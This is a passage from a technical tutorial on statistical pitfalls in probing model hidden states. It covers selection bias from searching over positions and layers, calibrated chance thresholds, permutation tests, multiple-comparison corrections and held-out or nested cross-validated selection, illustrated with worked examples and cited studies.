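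The locations of the best positions can help distinguish noise from information that moves between positions. With no signal and 100 independent positions, two subsets share the same best position only about 1% of the time, and the best positions are unrelated to the layout. If the information moves with the target, the best position should move with it too. Yoshida and colleagues found that the patches with high accuracy for a node's attributes shifted to the left side of the image when the node did. This check works best for strong signals, because when the signal is weak, another position will often score higher by chance.

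If information moves only when the layout changes, there is no reason to use more subsets than layouts. Rainforth and colleagues show that when the outer variable, here the layout, has only a few values, pooling all the samples for each value removes the need for many small inner samples. With the earlier 1,000 yes-or-no examples and no signal, two subsets of 500, one per layout, would give a score of 55.6%, compared with 62.5% for ten subsets of 100.

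### Indexing positions by role

A researcher can keep the advantage of the mean of maxima without searching by defining a position by its role in the input, such as the patch that contains the target or the last token of a character's name. Let *r*(*i*) be the position that has the chosen role in input *i*. The accuracy for that role is

$$\operatorname{acc}_{l,r}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(h_{i,l,r(i)}) = y_i\right]$$

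In the two-layout example, the role "patch that contains the target" scores 90% in both layouts, so its mean is 90% without taking a maximum. With no signal and 1,000 yes-or-no examples, a role chosen before scoring averages 50%. If the researcher tries five roles and reports the best, the expected score rises to only 51.8%, even if the roles' errors are independent.

Roles are most useful when inputs differ in length or wording. The fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next, so averaging over "token five" mixes unrelated things. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) needed roles for this reason in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, where they traced which connections inside a language model produce an answer, and at which positions. They divided each input into labelled spans, and they call the set of spans a schema. For example, the label "Subject" applies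 to "war" in a sentence about how long a war lasted, and to the longer phrase "Black Plague" in another sentence.

When a role covers several tokens or patches, the researcher has to choose one or average over them, and the better choice depends on the property. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 language models for facts about a word's spelling and measured accuracy above a baseline that used only simple features of the word. For the last letter, the word's last token scored 31 points above the baseline, while the average over all its tokens scored 18 points above. For the first letter, the average did better. They used the better of the two for each task but checked that their conclusions held with the other.

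Comparing roles can also reveal differences that a maximum over the layer would hide, because the maximum shows only that a property is decodable somewhere. Acharya and colleagues found almost no linearly decodable information about a word's length at the word itself, beyond what the baseline captured. When the prompt asked for the length and included three worked examples, accuracy at the last token of the prompt was 38 points above the baseline. This suggests that the models assemble the length where they have to answer, instead of storing it with the word.

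Earlier work gives some guidance on which roles to try. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models (2021)* tested whether probes could read an object's state, such as the contents of a beaker, from the words that mention it. For the beakers, tokens that referred to a different beaker did barely better than a baseline without a language model. In a text-based adventure game, however, reading an object's state from mentions of a different object was only 1–3% worse. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs (2024)* reports that the last token of a named subject loses information about itself and the tokens before it, while other types of token do not show this effect. The last token of a name may therefore be a good place to look for facts about the person but a poor one for the spelling of the name.

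The researcher should fix the role before seeing the scores, and the role must not depend on the label. Suppose the label is the direction of an arrow between two nodes in a fixed layout, and the researcher probes the patch that contains the arrowhead. That patch is near one node for a forward arrow and near the other for a backward arrow. If the hidden state encodes the patch's location in the image, the probe can predict the direction from the location alone. This is a realistic risk, since the linear probes in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) could almost always tell which of three places in a row an object occupied in new images. Probing the patch at one named node, whichever way the arrow points, avoids the problem.

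### When no role can be named in advance

Some properties have no natural position to probe, such as the number of edges in a diagram, which depends on the whole image. Others have an obvious position, but the network also stores the information elsewhere. Cui and colleagues used known layouts or bounding boxes to find the patches that showed each object, and trained their probes only on those patches. When they applied the same probes to the background, the predictions formed strips aligned with the objects, so the background patches also contained information about the objects' locations. A low score at the target's patch would therefore not show that the layer lacks the information.

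Inputs may also have too little structure in common. Haklay and colleagues needed the same spans to appear in the same order in every input, and they note that there is no agreed standard for a good schema. They used a language model to write the schemas, and the schemas were better when that model also received data on which tokens most influenced the output of the model under study. Choosing roles with such data is partly a search, so the examples used to choose them should be separate from those used for scoring. Haklay and colleagues used 500 examples to find the important connections and another 500 to evaluate them. A researcher who can't name a role at all can still choose the position for each layout on one part of the data and score it on another.

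### What error bars over subsets measure

To put an error bar on an average over subsets, researchers usually divide the standard deviation of the subset scores by the square root of the number of subsets. If the subsets are independent, this estimates how much the average would change with new subsets of the same kind. It includes chance differences in which test examples each subset contains and any real differences between layouts. It does not include the bias from taking a maximum, because that bias is present in every subset.

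The error bar can make a search over positions look more reliable than a measurement at one fixed position. In the example with ten subsets of 100 and no signal, the standard error is 0.7 points for the mean of maxima and 1.6 points for one position chosen in advance. Yet the mean of maxima is 12.5 points too high, while the fixed-position score is correct on average.

If several subsets contain versions of the same images, their errors will tend to be correlated and the error bar will be too short. The error bar also leaves out uncertainty from anything that all the subsets share. For instance, if the same trained probe is used on every subset, the error bar does not show how much the result would change with a different training set.

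Error bars over random seeds need the same care. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed models trained on recordings of brain activity. On some benchmarks, each seed split the people into new training and test groups, so the spread over seeds included differences between people. On others the split was fixed, and probing a pretrained model gave the same score for every seed. Jeon and colleagues reported those scores without error bars, since a bar of zero width would have suggested perfect precision. They also found that choosing the best layer on the test data raised scores by an average of 0.034 and at most 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1.

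## Chance-level thresholds and thresholds calibrated for the search

Many probing studies call a property decodable when accuracy is above one divided by the number of labels, which is 50% for a yes-or-no property. A probe that guesses gets this score on average, so it scores higher about half the time. A threshold that protects against luck has to be higher, by an amount that depends on the number of independent test examples, the number of positions searched, and how the researcher combined the scores.

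### How often a guessing probe passes

On 200 balanced yes-or-no examples, a guessing probe gets exactly 100 right with probability 5.6%. Higher and lower scores are equally likely, so the probe scores above 50% about 47% of the time. In a layer with 100 uninformative positions, about 47 will be "above chance", and a map that marks them will wrongly suggest that nearly half the positions carry information.

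A larger test set does not solve this. The scores move closer to 50%, but nearly half of them are still above it. The pass rate is also about 47% with eight labels and 800 examples, where the threshold is 12.5%.

A significance test uses a cutoff that a guessing probe rarely reaches. For one position chosen in advance and 200 yes-or-no examples, the 5% cutoff is 113 correct answers, or 56.5%. The simplest adjustment for searching several positions is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. If the researcher searches 100 positions, each must pass at the 0.05% level, which takes 124 correct answers, or 62%. If the search covers all 576 patches of an image, the cutoff is about 64%.

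### When one over the number of labels is the wrong chance level

Suppose 70% of the test diagrams have no path between two nodes. A probe that has learned only this frequency can answer "no path" every time and score 70%. Yauney and Mimno prove that a classifier that picks labels uniformly at random has an average accuracy of one divided by the number of labels, however unbalanced the data are. But a trained probe without useful information tends to favour the common labels.

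Let π*ₖ* be the share of test examples with label *k*, and *gₖ* the share of the probe's answers that are *k*. If the answers are unrelated to the labels, the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, g_k$$

This equals 1/*K* if either the test labels or the probe's answers are evenly spread. A balanced test set therefore gives a chance level of 1/*K* even if the probe gives one answer more often than the others. With an unbalanced test set, a researcher can average the accuracies for each label, which again gives 1/*K* for an uninformative probe. Alternatively, they can compare the ordinary accuracy with the share of the most common label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries, uses this majority baseline for probes that label parts of speech.

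The chance level also changes if the probe can give an answer that is never right on the test set. In pilot experiments, Yoshida and colleagues found probes that scored 100% on some patches by a shortcut. For example, a probe meant to predict the colour of node A would output the colour of whatever node was in the patch. The researchers therefore added an "absent" label and left the target out of half of the training images. Every test image contained the target, so "absent" was always wrong there.

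If an uninformative probe answers "absent" on a share *q* of the test images, and the *K* real labels are balanced, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1-q}{K}$$

The probe gives a real label with probability 1 − *q*, and that label is right with probability 1/*K*. If *q* is one half, as in the training data, the probe's average accuracy is 6.25% on eight colours and 25% on the direction of an arrow. Yoshida and colleagues kept the threshold at 1/*K*, which is 12.5% and 50% in these cases. On 200 arrow images, 50% is about eight standard deviations above that probe's average, so the threshold is very strict at such positions.

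It is much weaker at positions where the probe can detect the target but not what it looks like. *q* is close to zero there, so the expected accuracy returns to 1/*K* and nearly half of such positions pass by luck. Some positions may well be like this, because training rewarded probes for detecting the target. Since *q* can differ between positions, no single corrected chance level is right for a whole layer.

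### Near-duplicates and effective sample size

The cutoffs above assume that all 200 test examples are independent. If they come in groups of *m* similar items, survey statisticians use a standard formula for the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the probe's successes on two items from the same group. In the earlier example of 200 images, with 20 versions each of ten diagrams, *ρ* was 1, so the effective sample size was 10. Even a *ρ* of 0.2 reduces the effective sample size to 42. The standard deviation of a guessing probe's accuracy is then 7.7 points, compared with 3.5 for 200 independent images, and the 5% cutoff for a single position rises to about 63%.

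The correlation between examples can differ by position. A patch that looks the same in every version of a diagram has a smaller effective sample size than a patch that changes, so its score is noisier. A search for the highest score tends to pick these noisier positions.

Grouping can also make scores less variable. Some studies use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a word or two and have opposite labels. A probe that gives both sentences the same answer gets exactly one right, so *ρ* is negative and the score varies less than it would for independent sentences.

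The choice of independent unit depends on the claim. Each of Yoshida and colleagues' test subsets has 100 images per label, all with the same node layout. The images are the relevant units for a claim about that layout, but a claim about diagrams in general also depends on the number of layouts, which is far smaller. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) applies this reasoning to repeated runs of a model by counting each random seed as one observation at each tested point in its significance tests.

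### The max-statistic permutation test

A researcher can estimate the cutoff by running the search on shuffled labels instead of deriving it from a formula. The max-statistic permutation test does this as follows.

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record the final score. This might be best-position accuracy in one layer, or the mean of maxima over several subsets.
2. Shuffle the labels between independent groups, so that all versions of one diagram receive the same new label.
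3. Refit every probe on the shuffled training labels, and repeat any tuning of its settings.
4. Score every position against the shuffled test labels, then take the same maximum and the same average as in the real analysis.
5. Store the resulting number, and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

If *S* is the real score and *S*₁ to *S_B* are the scores from *B* shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S_b \ge S\}}{B+1}$$

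The numerator counts the shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels, plus one for the real labels, because they are also a possible arrangement. With 999 shuffles, the 95% cutoff is the 50th-highest shuffled score, and a real score above it is significant at the 5% level.

Without the extra one, a researcher who ran 20 shuffles and saw no higher score would report a p-value of zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that, with the correction, the error rate stays at or below the stated level for any number of shuffles. The number only determines the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100. Trying every possible order is rarely feasible. *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods* calculates that 80 samples can be arranged in about 7 × 10¹¹⁸ ways, and gives 10,000 random shuffles as an example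 of a sufficient number.

The test applies unchanged to the mean of maxima. In the earlier example with ten subsets of 100 yes-or-no examples and 100 independent positions, the shuffled scores would average about 62.5%, and the 95% cutoff would be about 63.6%. A reported score of 62% would be far above 50%, with a small error bar, but slightly below the average for data with no signal.

### Which labels to shuffle

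The shuffled data must be as likely as the real data if the hidden states carry no information about the label, a condition called exchangeability. It fails if the shuffle breaks up groups that belong together. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a review of methods for decoding brain scans, gives the example of successive scans of one person, which are similar because they are close in time. Researchers who compare a group of people can treat the people as exchangeable instead of the scans. For minimal pairs, the corresponding solution is to swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs.

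With very few independent groups, the test may be unable to reach significance. Suppose all the training and test images are versions of six diagrams, three for each label. There are then only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels everywhere gives the same accuracy once the probes are refitted, so at least two of the 20 assignments match the real score, and the p-value can't be lower than 10%. Making more versions of the same six diagrams would not change this.

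If a probe has an "absent" label, the researcher should leave the "absent" labels in place and shuffle the colours or directions only among training images that contain the target. Shuffling all the training labels would prevent the refitted probes from learning when the target is missing. Since half the labels are "absent", the probes would give that answer most of the time and score close to zero on the test images, so almost any real probe would beat them. With the restricted shuffle, the refitted probes can still detect the target, and their scores reflect the right value of *q* at each position.

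### Why correlated positions are not a problem

Each shuffle changes the labels but keeps the hidden states the same. If two neighbouring patches have nearly identical hidden states, their probes will make nearly the same predictions on the shuffled labels too. The shuffled maxima therefore include the effect of this redundancy, so the researcher does not have to estimate any correlations.

This works only if every position gets the same shuffle. Separate shuffles for each position would make the errors independent, and the cutoff would usually be too high. For this reason, *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* keeps each shuffle fixed across all locations in the brain.

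The cutoff also protects claims about individual positions. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on mapping nerve fibres, explains that a set of tests contains at least one false positive if and only if the largest score is above the threshold. If the largest no-signal score exceeds the cutoff in only 5% of studies, then in 95% of studies no uninformative position exceeds it. A researcher may therefore mark every position above the cutoff, not just the best one. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) points out that a lower-ranked score would not give this guarantee, because some other location could always have scored higher. A test on the mean of maxima gives a single result for the whole layer, so it does not support claims about single positions.

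### Shuffling only the test labels

A faster version keeps the trained probes, shuffles only the test labels, and recounts how many predictions match. If the training and test examples are independent, this is a valid test of whether these particular probes' predictions are related to the labels. It also handles skewed labels and "absent" answers, because the predictions stay the same.

Shuffling only the test labels can miss leaks between the training and test data. Suppose versions of the same diagram appear in both sets, and the probes have memorised each diagram's label. The real score will be close to 100%, but the shuffled scores will fall to about 50%, so the result will look highly significant. If the researcher shuffles the labels by diagram and refits the probes, the probes will memorise the new labels just as easily. The shuffled scores will then also be close to 100%, which reveals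 the leak. Refitting is also necessary with cross-validation, because each example is used for training in some rounds and for testing in another.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) measured the effect of keeping a fitted probe fixed in a related test, which checks whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training by probing for a difference between those questions and similar unseen ones. In simulations with no such difference, a method that resampled the questions but kept the probe fixed gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe.

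Any other step that depends on the data needs the same treatment. Braun's score included a correction for ordinary differences between the two sets of questions, which the permutation test held fixed. When recomputed on different random splits, the correction varied more than the shuffled scores did. When Braun accounted for this variation, the p-value of the study's only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

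### What the test costs

A permutation test does not require running the network again, because the hidden states can be saved and reused. The computation goes into fitting probes. Separate probes for 576 patches in each of 32 layers require 18,432 fits, and 999 shuffles would add over 18 million more. With one shared probe per layer, the same number of shuffles takes about 32,000 fits. Tuning multiplies these numbers. Yoshida and colleagues ran three trials of different probe settings, with 1,000 passes over the training data, and a full permutation test would repeat all of this for every shuffle.

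Some probes, such as ridge regression (a linear method with a penalty on large weights), don't need to be refit for each shuffle. Ridge regression's predictions are the labels multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the hidden states, so the researcher can compute the matrix once and then do a single multiplication per shuffle. Braun uses a probe of this type. The usual softmax probe has no such matrix and must be refit for each shuffle.

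A researcher can also save effort by running fewer shuffles. Nineteen are enough for a valid test at the 5% level, but the real score then has to beat all 19. A borderline result could also change with a new set of shuffles.

### The dead salmon and the origin of the method

Brain-imaging researchers faced this problem well before probing became common. A functional MRI scan records a signal related to blood flow at tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a response. Andrew Holmes and colleagues brought permutation tests into the field in 1996. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002), by Thomas Nichols and Holmes, is a practical introduction to them. It emphasises that the tests need few assumptions and account for the number of voxels, though they take more computing time.

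Many researchers still reported uncorrected results. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed what could go wrong in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with that during rest.

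Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight would pass by chance if the test's assumptions held. After either of two standard corrections for the number of voxels, no voxel was significant, even at a lenient level of 25%. One correction controlled the false-discovery rate and the other used the theory of smooth random fields; neither used a permutation test.

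*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. It tested summary features from every layer for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some of the correlations were significant without correction. The paper calls this the easy case because an ordinary correction for multiple comparisons removes the significant results.

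### Bonferroni, Holm, false-discovery control and the analytic baseline

The Bonferroni correction requires only a p-value for each position, and it limits the chance of any false positive regardless of how the positions depend on each other. It is stricter than necessary when the positions are strongly correlated. The next table compares several rules for a layer with 100 positions and 200 independent yes-or-no examples. The last two columns show how often a layer without information passes each rule.

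| Rule for the best position | Correct answers needed | Passes if positions are independent | Passes if their correlation is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 101 | Almost always | About 77% |
| 5% cutoff for one position | 113 | 98% | About 15% |
| Above the expected best of 100 independent guessers | 118 | 49% | About 4% |
| Bonferroni correction | 124 | 4% | Under 1% |
| Max-statistic permutation test | 124 if independent, about 118 if correlated | At most 5% | At most 5% |

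With strongly correlated positions, a best score of 60% would pass the permutation test but fail the Bonferroni correction. The Bonferroni correction also needs many more shuffles if each position's p-value comes from a permutation test. For 576 patches, a p-value has to be 0.000087 or lower, which takes at least 11,519 shuffles, compared with at least 19 for a permutation test on the maximum score.

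Holm's method improves on Bonferroni when several positions carry information. It compares the smallest of *T* p-values with 5%/*T*, the next with 5%/(*T* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The test for the best position is the same as Bonferroni's, so Holm's method can find additional positions only in a layer whose best position passes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses it for a small set of planned comparisons. The study removed directions from a model's hidden states and compared each effect with the effects of 500 random directions, which made the smallest possible p-value about 0.002. The p-values for all eight main results remained at or below 0.02 after Holm's correction.

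False-discovery control limits the expected share of false positives among the positions that pass. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *k* × 5%/*T*. The *k* positions with the smallest p-values pass. If 20 of 100 positions pass, the cutoff is a p-value of 1%, or 58.5% accuracy in the example, instead of 62%. This method suits a map of where information is located, if readers accept that about one in 20 marked positions may be a false positive. If no position has any information, every position that passes is a false positive, so the method also limits the chance that any position passes to 5%. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

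Correcting for testing many layers does not correct for a search over positions within each layer. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) ran 1,000 shuffles in every layer, recomputed its measure each time, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the resulting p-values. It also required the effect to have the same direction in all four models. If a study took the best position in each layer but calculated p-values as if it had tested only one, the same correction would not fix them, because they would already be too small when it was applied.

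The analytic baseline for guessing classifiers, derived earlier, needs no shuffling or retraining. Yauney and Mimno also give the probability that the best of *T* independent guessers gets at least *c* answers right:

$$1 - F(c-1)^T$$

As before, *F*(*k*) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* right. With 100 positions and 200 yes-or-no examples, the best position has a 25% chance of scoring at least 60% by guessing, and about a 4% chance of scoring at least 62%. This calculation is a useful first check on a published result because it needs only the number of examples, positions and labels. It is too strict if positions are positively correlated, and can be much too lenient if the test set contains near-duplicates. A permutation test that shuffles by group deals with both problems.

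### How a low threshold moves the first layer

Researchers often report the first layer where a property becomes decodable, which depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the best-position accuracies in six successive layers are 58%, 60%, 59%, 61%, 67% and 75%, with 100 independent positions and 200 yes-or-no examples. The property first appears in layer 1 with a threshold of 50%, in layer 2 with a threshold of 60%, and in layer 5 with the calibrated cutoff of 62%. Since the researcher also searches over layers, the maximum in each shuffle should cover all six, which raises the cutoff to about 64% but doesn't change the result from layer 5.

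*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) defines the onset layer as the first layer with a test accuracy of at least 60%. The study probed a 16-layer language model with one billion parameters at 37 points early in its training. The probes had to distinguish, for example, "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Each probe read the average hidden state over all tokens, so the study searched over layers but not positions.

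One of the four datasets had 40 test pairs, or 80 sentences. If we treat the sentences as independent, a probe at chance level has a probability of just under 5% of reaching 60% accuracy, so the rule is reasonable for a single layer. But if the first eight layers carry no information and have independent errors, the probability that at least one reaches 60% is about 32%. Errors in neighbouring layers are probably correlated, which lowers that probability. Whenever one of these layers does reach 60%, the reported onset is too early.

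The model's scores before training show how low the threshold is. Accuracy on the main moral dataset already averaged 58.6% over the layers. In the six moral categories, each tested on 16 sentences, the best layer scored between 62.5% and 75%. The best of 16 independent guessers is expected to score 72% on 16 examples, so luck is enough to explain scores like these.

Reblitz-Richardson also measured how accurate a classifier could be using word counts alone, without the language model. This text-only floor was 86% for the moral pairs, 80% for positive and negative sentiment, 63% for pairs where the moral difference depends on context, and 59% for grammatical errors. In three of the four datasets, a layer could pass the 60% threshold and still score below this floor.

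The floor also helps explain when each property seemed to emerge during training. The study dated emergence to the first checkpoint where accuracy averaged over layers reached 70%. The four properties reached 70% after 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 6,000 training steps, in the order of their floors. At step 1,000, the moral probe scored 76%, ten points below its floor. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether the model had learned moral context or the words were just easy to tell apart.

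For the context-dependent pairs, the study's threshold was ten points above the floor, or about 73%. Accuracy at step 5,000 was 70.9%, which is below that threshold. The fully trained model provides better evidence. Probes trained on three types of sentence scored 84.8% on the fourth, compared with 59.8% for a word-based classifier.

Even a calibrated cutoff does not identify the layer where information first exists, because a layer whose accuracy falls just below the cutoff may carry a weak signal. A larger test set would lower the cutoff and could move the onset earlier, so onsets from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. Plotting accuracy at every layer alongside that layer's 95% cutoff is more informative, as is testing the difference between two layers directly before claiming that something changes between them.

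### What a significant result leaves open

A score can pass a calibrated test even if the effect is tiny. With 10,000 independent yes-or-no examples and 100 positions, the Bonferroni cutoff is only about 51.6%. A probe with 52% accuracy would pass, although it would be wrong on almost half of new examples. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect, and the best-position accuracy overstates it, so the researcher needs to estimate it from data not used in the search.

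The source of the signal is also uncertain. Shuffling removes every connection between the inputs and the labels, including connections through irrelevant cues such as the grey mark in the earlier arrow example, so the real labels can beat the shuffled ones because of such a cue alone. Braun similarly rejects comparisons between benchmark questions and newer questions because the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary, which no statistical method can correct. The test doesn't show that training created the signal either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports layers that clearly beat guessing but don't beat networks with random weights.

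Finally, the model may not use the information. In an exploratory experiment on a larger, seven-billion-parameter model, Reblitz-Richardson compared the layer where probes worked best with the layer where changing the hidden states had the largest effect on the output. At the last checkpoint, probing accuracy peaked at layer 10 and the causal effect at layer 0. The exact probing peak is unreliable because many layers had accuracies close to 100%, and the experiment had no control for whether the effect was specific to moral content. *Refit the Probe* argues that one kind of intervention, removing a single direction from the hidden states, does not test whether the model needs the information.

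## Choosing the position on held-out data

A calibrated threshold helps a researcher decide whether a best-position score could be luck, but the score is still inflated. To estimate the probe's accuracy on new inputs, the researcher can choose the position using one part of the data and score the probe at that position on another part. This method is called held-out selection.

### Training, selection and test sets

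The simplest version divides the labelled inputs into three parts.

1. Train the probes for every layer and position on the training set.
2. Measure their accuracy on the selection set, which most papers call the validation set, and pick the layer and position with the highest accuracy.
3. Score that one probe on the test set, once, and report the result.

In symbols, the chosen layer and position and the reported score are

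$$(\hat l,\hat t)=\arg\max_{l,t}\ \operatorname{acc}_{l,t}(D_{\text{select}}),\qquad \text{score}=\operatorname{acc}_{\hat l,\hat t}(D_{\text{test}})$$

A position that scores well by luck on the selection set has no advantage on the test set if the two sets contain unrelated examples. With 100 uninformative positions in one layer and 200 yes-or-no examples in each set, the chosen position averages 58.9% on the selection set and 50% on the test set. Because the researcher scores only one position on the test set, they can use the ordinary 5% significance cutoff of 56.5% accuracy, instead of the 62% needed after a search over 100 positions.

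Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, used this design to choose layers. They probed the last token of each text in six language models, on six datasets with yes-or-no labels, and repeated everything on five random splits. Each split put about 64% of the examples in the training set, 16% in the selection set and 20% in the test set. For each layer, they used the selection set to decide how strongly to penalise large weights, then refitted the probe on the training and selection sets together. Refitting gives the probe more training data without biasing the result, because the test set is still untouched. Their own probe scored 86.6% on average at the layer with the highest selection accuracy, and 81.9% averaged over all layers. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the choice of layer matters.

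### Nested cross-validation

Three separate sets may each be too small if there are only a few hundred labelled inputs. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. It divides the inputs into, say, five folds, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test fold. But if a researcher compares positions by cross-validated accuracy and reports the highest one, the score is inflated again. Each prediction is for an example that the probe did not train on, but the researcher uses the same predictions to choose the position and to score it.

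Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this inflation on artificial data resembling gene measurements. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes, with 6,000 random numbers per sample and no difference between the classes. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error rate found. This rate was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one classifier and in 38% for the other. On new samples, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance.

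Their solution was nested cross-validation, which treats the search as part of the training. For a probing study, it works as follows.

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Run the whole search on the remaining inputs, using a second, inner cross-validation to compare layers, positions and probe settings.
3. Refit the winning probe on all the remaining inputs, and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat this for every outer fold and average the scores.

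Varma and Simon found that the nested estimate was very close to the error on new samples, both for pure noise and for data in which ten of the 6,000 numbers differed between the classes. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Mervyn Stone had described the same procedure before them. In simulations on pure noise, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that nested cross-validation and a simple split into training and test data both gave chance-level results at every sample size.

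The main drawback is computation. With five outer and five inner folds, each candidate needs 25 fits, so separate probes for 576 patches in each of 32 layers would take about 460,000 fits. Choosing among a few positions, or using one shared probe per layer, requires far fewer.

The search may select different positions in different outer folds, so the average score is not the score of any single probe. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that cross-validated error describes the method of building a model, and that the model for future use should be built from all the samples. Researchers can likewise rerun the search on all the data to choose a final position, and report the nested score as an estimate for the procedure that selected it. They should also report how often each position was selected across the outer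 folds.

### Choosing the position on the other subsets

Researchers who divide their test data into subsets can replace the mean of maxima with leave-one-subset-out selection. For each subset, they pick the position with the highest average accuracy on the other subsets and score it on the one left out. The next table shows this with invented accuracies for three positions on three equal-sized subsets.

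| | Subset 1 | Subset 2 | Subset 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 57% | 49% | 52% | 52.7% |
| Position 2 | 46% | 56% | 51% | 51.0% |
| Position 3 | 50% | 48% | 55% | 51.0% |
| Highest in the subset | 57% | 56% | 55% | 56.0% |
| Position chosen on the other two subsets | Position 2 | Position 1 | Position 1 | |
| Score of the chosen position | 46% | 49% | 52% | 49.0% |

When subset 1 is held out, position 2 has the highest average accuracy on subsets 2 and 3 (53.5%), but it scores 46% on subset 1. The mean of maxima is 56%, while leave-one-subset-out selection gives 49%. If no position carries information and the subsets are independent, the leave-one-subset-out score averages 50% over repeated studies.

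Leave-one-subset-out selection tests whether the same position works in every subset, so it fails if the information is at different positions in different subsets. In the earlier example with five shapes, the target was in patch 1 in one layout and patch 2 in the other. Selecting on the first layout gives patch 1, which scores 20% on the second, and selecting on the second gives patch 2, which scores 20% on the first. The final score would be 20%, which is chance, even though a probe on the correct patch identifies the shape with 90% accuracy in both layouts.

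The solution is to split the images within each layout. The researcher chooses a patch using half of a layout's images, scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This procedure, known as cross-fitting, scores each image exactly once. It gives about 90% in the five-shape example and still averages chance accuracy when there is no signal. The resulting claim is narrower, because choosing a patch requires labelled images of each layout. For a new layout, the researcher would have to define the position by its role.

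### What the held-out score estimates

A held-out score estimates the performance of the whole selection procedure. Let *a*ₜ be the true accuracy of position *t*. If the procedure picks position *t* with probability *P*(*t̂* = *t*), then for probes that are already trained, the score averages

$$\sum_t P(\hat t = t)\,a_t \ \le\ \max_t a_t$$

This average can't exceed the true accuracy of the best position, and the two are equal only if the procedure always picks a position as good as the best. Best-position accuracy is, on average, at least as high as that true accuracy, so the two scores give approximate lower and upper limits on it.

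The limits can be far apart. The table shows a case where one position in a layer has a true accuracy of 56%, 99 others are at chance, and errors are independent. The last column gives best-position accuracy on a set the same size as the selection set.

| Examples used for selection | Chance of picking the informative position | Expected held-out score | Expected best-position accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
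| 200 | 23% | 51.4% | 59.4% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 55.3% | 56.1% |

With 200 selection examples, the held-out score is almost at chance, although a probe could read the information in the layer with 56% accuracy. A low held-out score therefore does not prove that the information is absent, because the selection set may have been too small to reveal it.

A larger search can make the choice worse. Suppose only one position is informative, with a true accuracy of 65%, and the selection set has 100 examples. A search over 20 positions finds that position about 86% of the time, and the held-out score averages about 63%. A search over 576 positions finds it only 47% of the time, and the held-out score falls to 57%, even though best-position accuracy on the selection set rises from about 65% to 67%.

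Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated the same problem when tuning a classifier's settings. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and adjusted the settings step by step to reduce the cross-validated error. This error kept falling, but the true error stopped falling after about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. They concluded that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias, because a search will favor settings that score well by chance. Researchers should also repeat the selection every time they fit a model to a new sample.

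An unstable choice does no harm if the candidates are equally good. If 20 positions all have a true accuracy of 70%, the chosen position may change with every new selection set, but its held-out score will still average 70%.

### Leaks between selection and test data

Held-out selection works only if luck in the selection data is independent of luck in the test data, which isn't true when the two sets contain related examples. Suppose both sets contain versions of the ten diagrams from the earlier example. If a patch looks the same in every version of a diagram, a probe on that patch will get the diagram right in both sets or wrong in both. With no signal, the best of ten such patches would still average 74% on held-out data, the same as the best-position score.

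The usual remedy is to keep each group of related examples in a single set. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written reasoning in language models, grouped its cross-validation folds by the question each example was based on. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, paired 306 true facts with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be deceptive, and split the data by fact. Researchers have to keep each group within one of the three sets, because separating only the training data from the rest would not prevent the problem with the ten diagrams.

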